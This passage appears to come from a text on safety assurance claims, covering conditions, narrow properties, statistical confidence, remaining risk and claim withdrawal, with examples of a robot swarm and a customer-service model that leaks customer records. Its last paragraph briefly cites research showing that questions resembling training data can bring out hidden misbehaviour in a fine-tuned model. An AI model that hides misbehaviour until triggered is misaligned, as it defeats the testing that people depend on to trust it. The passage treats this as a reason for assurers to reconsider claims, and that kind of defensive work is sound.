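The conditions belong in the claim because a component can be safe in one system and dangerous in another. Leveson's example is the inertial reference system, which tracks a rocket's motion. It worked safely in the Ariane 4. Engineers reused it unchanged in the Ariane 5, which had a different launch trajectory, and it contributed to the loss of that rocket on its first flight. If the claim for the component had named the Ariane 4's trajectory, the engineers would have had a warning that the old evidence didn't apply.

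Each condition must also be checkable, and crowding is harder to check than the number of robots. If nobody can tell when a condition fails, the assurer should test the system without relying on that condition, or choose a different one.

#### Property and confidence

The property should be narrow enough for two people to agree on whether the system has broken it. The cloakroom claim covers one hazard and does not cover collisions, lost jackets or robots that move all evening without doing any work. Each of those needs its own claim and evidence, which the argument patterns in AERoS are designed to organise. A promise of equal treatment would need evidence from pairs of runs, because a collection of individual conversations can't support it.

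The 95% figure comes from the 3/*n* rule and doesn't mean that the swarm has a 95% chance of behaving well. The rule assumes that the reviewers notice every failure. If they miss one leak in five, the upper limit on the customer-service model's leaks rises from 20 a day to 25.

A proof supports a conditional claim: an assurer might write that the robots can't exceed 0.5 m/s if the motors and the speed limiter behave as the model assumes. The proof itself has no percentage attached, but the assumption about the motors needs separate evidence. When a judgement rests on experience and not on a proof or a count, the assurer should say so. Combining the proof, the count and the judgement into a single number would hide which of them a reader should doubt.

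#### Remaining risk

A low failure rate often looks less reassuring when it is restated as the risk over actual use. A four-hour event contains 72 periods of 200 seconds. If the failure rate per period is below 1 in 1,000 and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure during the event is up to 1 − 0.999⁷² ≈ 7%. To show that this chance is below 1%, the team would need about 21,600 trials without a failure, or 50 days of continuous running.

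At that point, changing the design makes more sense than further testing. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggested a Bluetooth beacon that would keep robots away from the door. A worker stationed nearby could limit the harm if one got through.

The customer-service model needs a change even more urgently, because few shops would tolerate 20 leaks a day. Another 3,000 clean conversations would only halve the upper limit. If the shop's software gives the model only the current customer's records, the model can't look up anyone else's. The assurer can then base most of the claim on that restriction and use the conversations to check for leaks by other routes, such as details the model memorised in training.

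#### Withdrawal

Before the system goes into use, an assurer should decide what would justify withdrawing the claim, because at that point nobody has a reason to explain away an awkward event. A single blockage in front of the exit ends the clean record on which the figure of 1 in 1,000 depends, so the assurer has to suspend the claim and find out what happened, even though one blockage doesn't prove that the rate is higher.

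Near misses can give an earlier warning. If robots never stopped at the exit for more than 2 seconds during testing, a 4-second stop in use still satisfies the property but suggests that conditions have changed. A failure of the monitoring system should also suspend the claim, because a log without violations is not evidence that the property held if the sensor at the exit is broken.

New knowledge can undermine a claim even when the system hasn't changed. An assurer who had tested a fine-tuned model only with ordinary questions would have had to reconsider the claim after Dubiński and colleagues showed that questions resembling the training data could bring out hidden misbehaviour. The system can sometimes stay in use after the claim is withdrawn. For example, a shop using the model could let it answer questions about opening hours, with no access to customers' records, while testers try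 the new questions on it.
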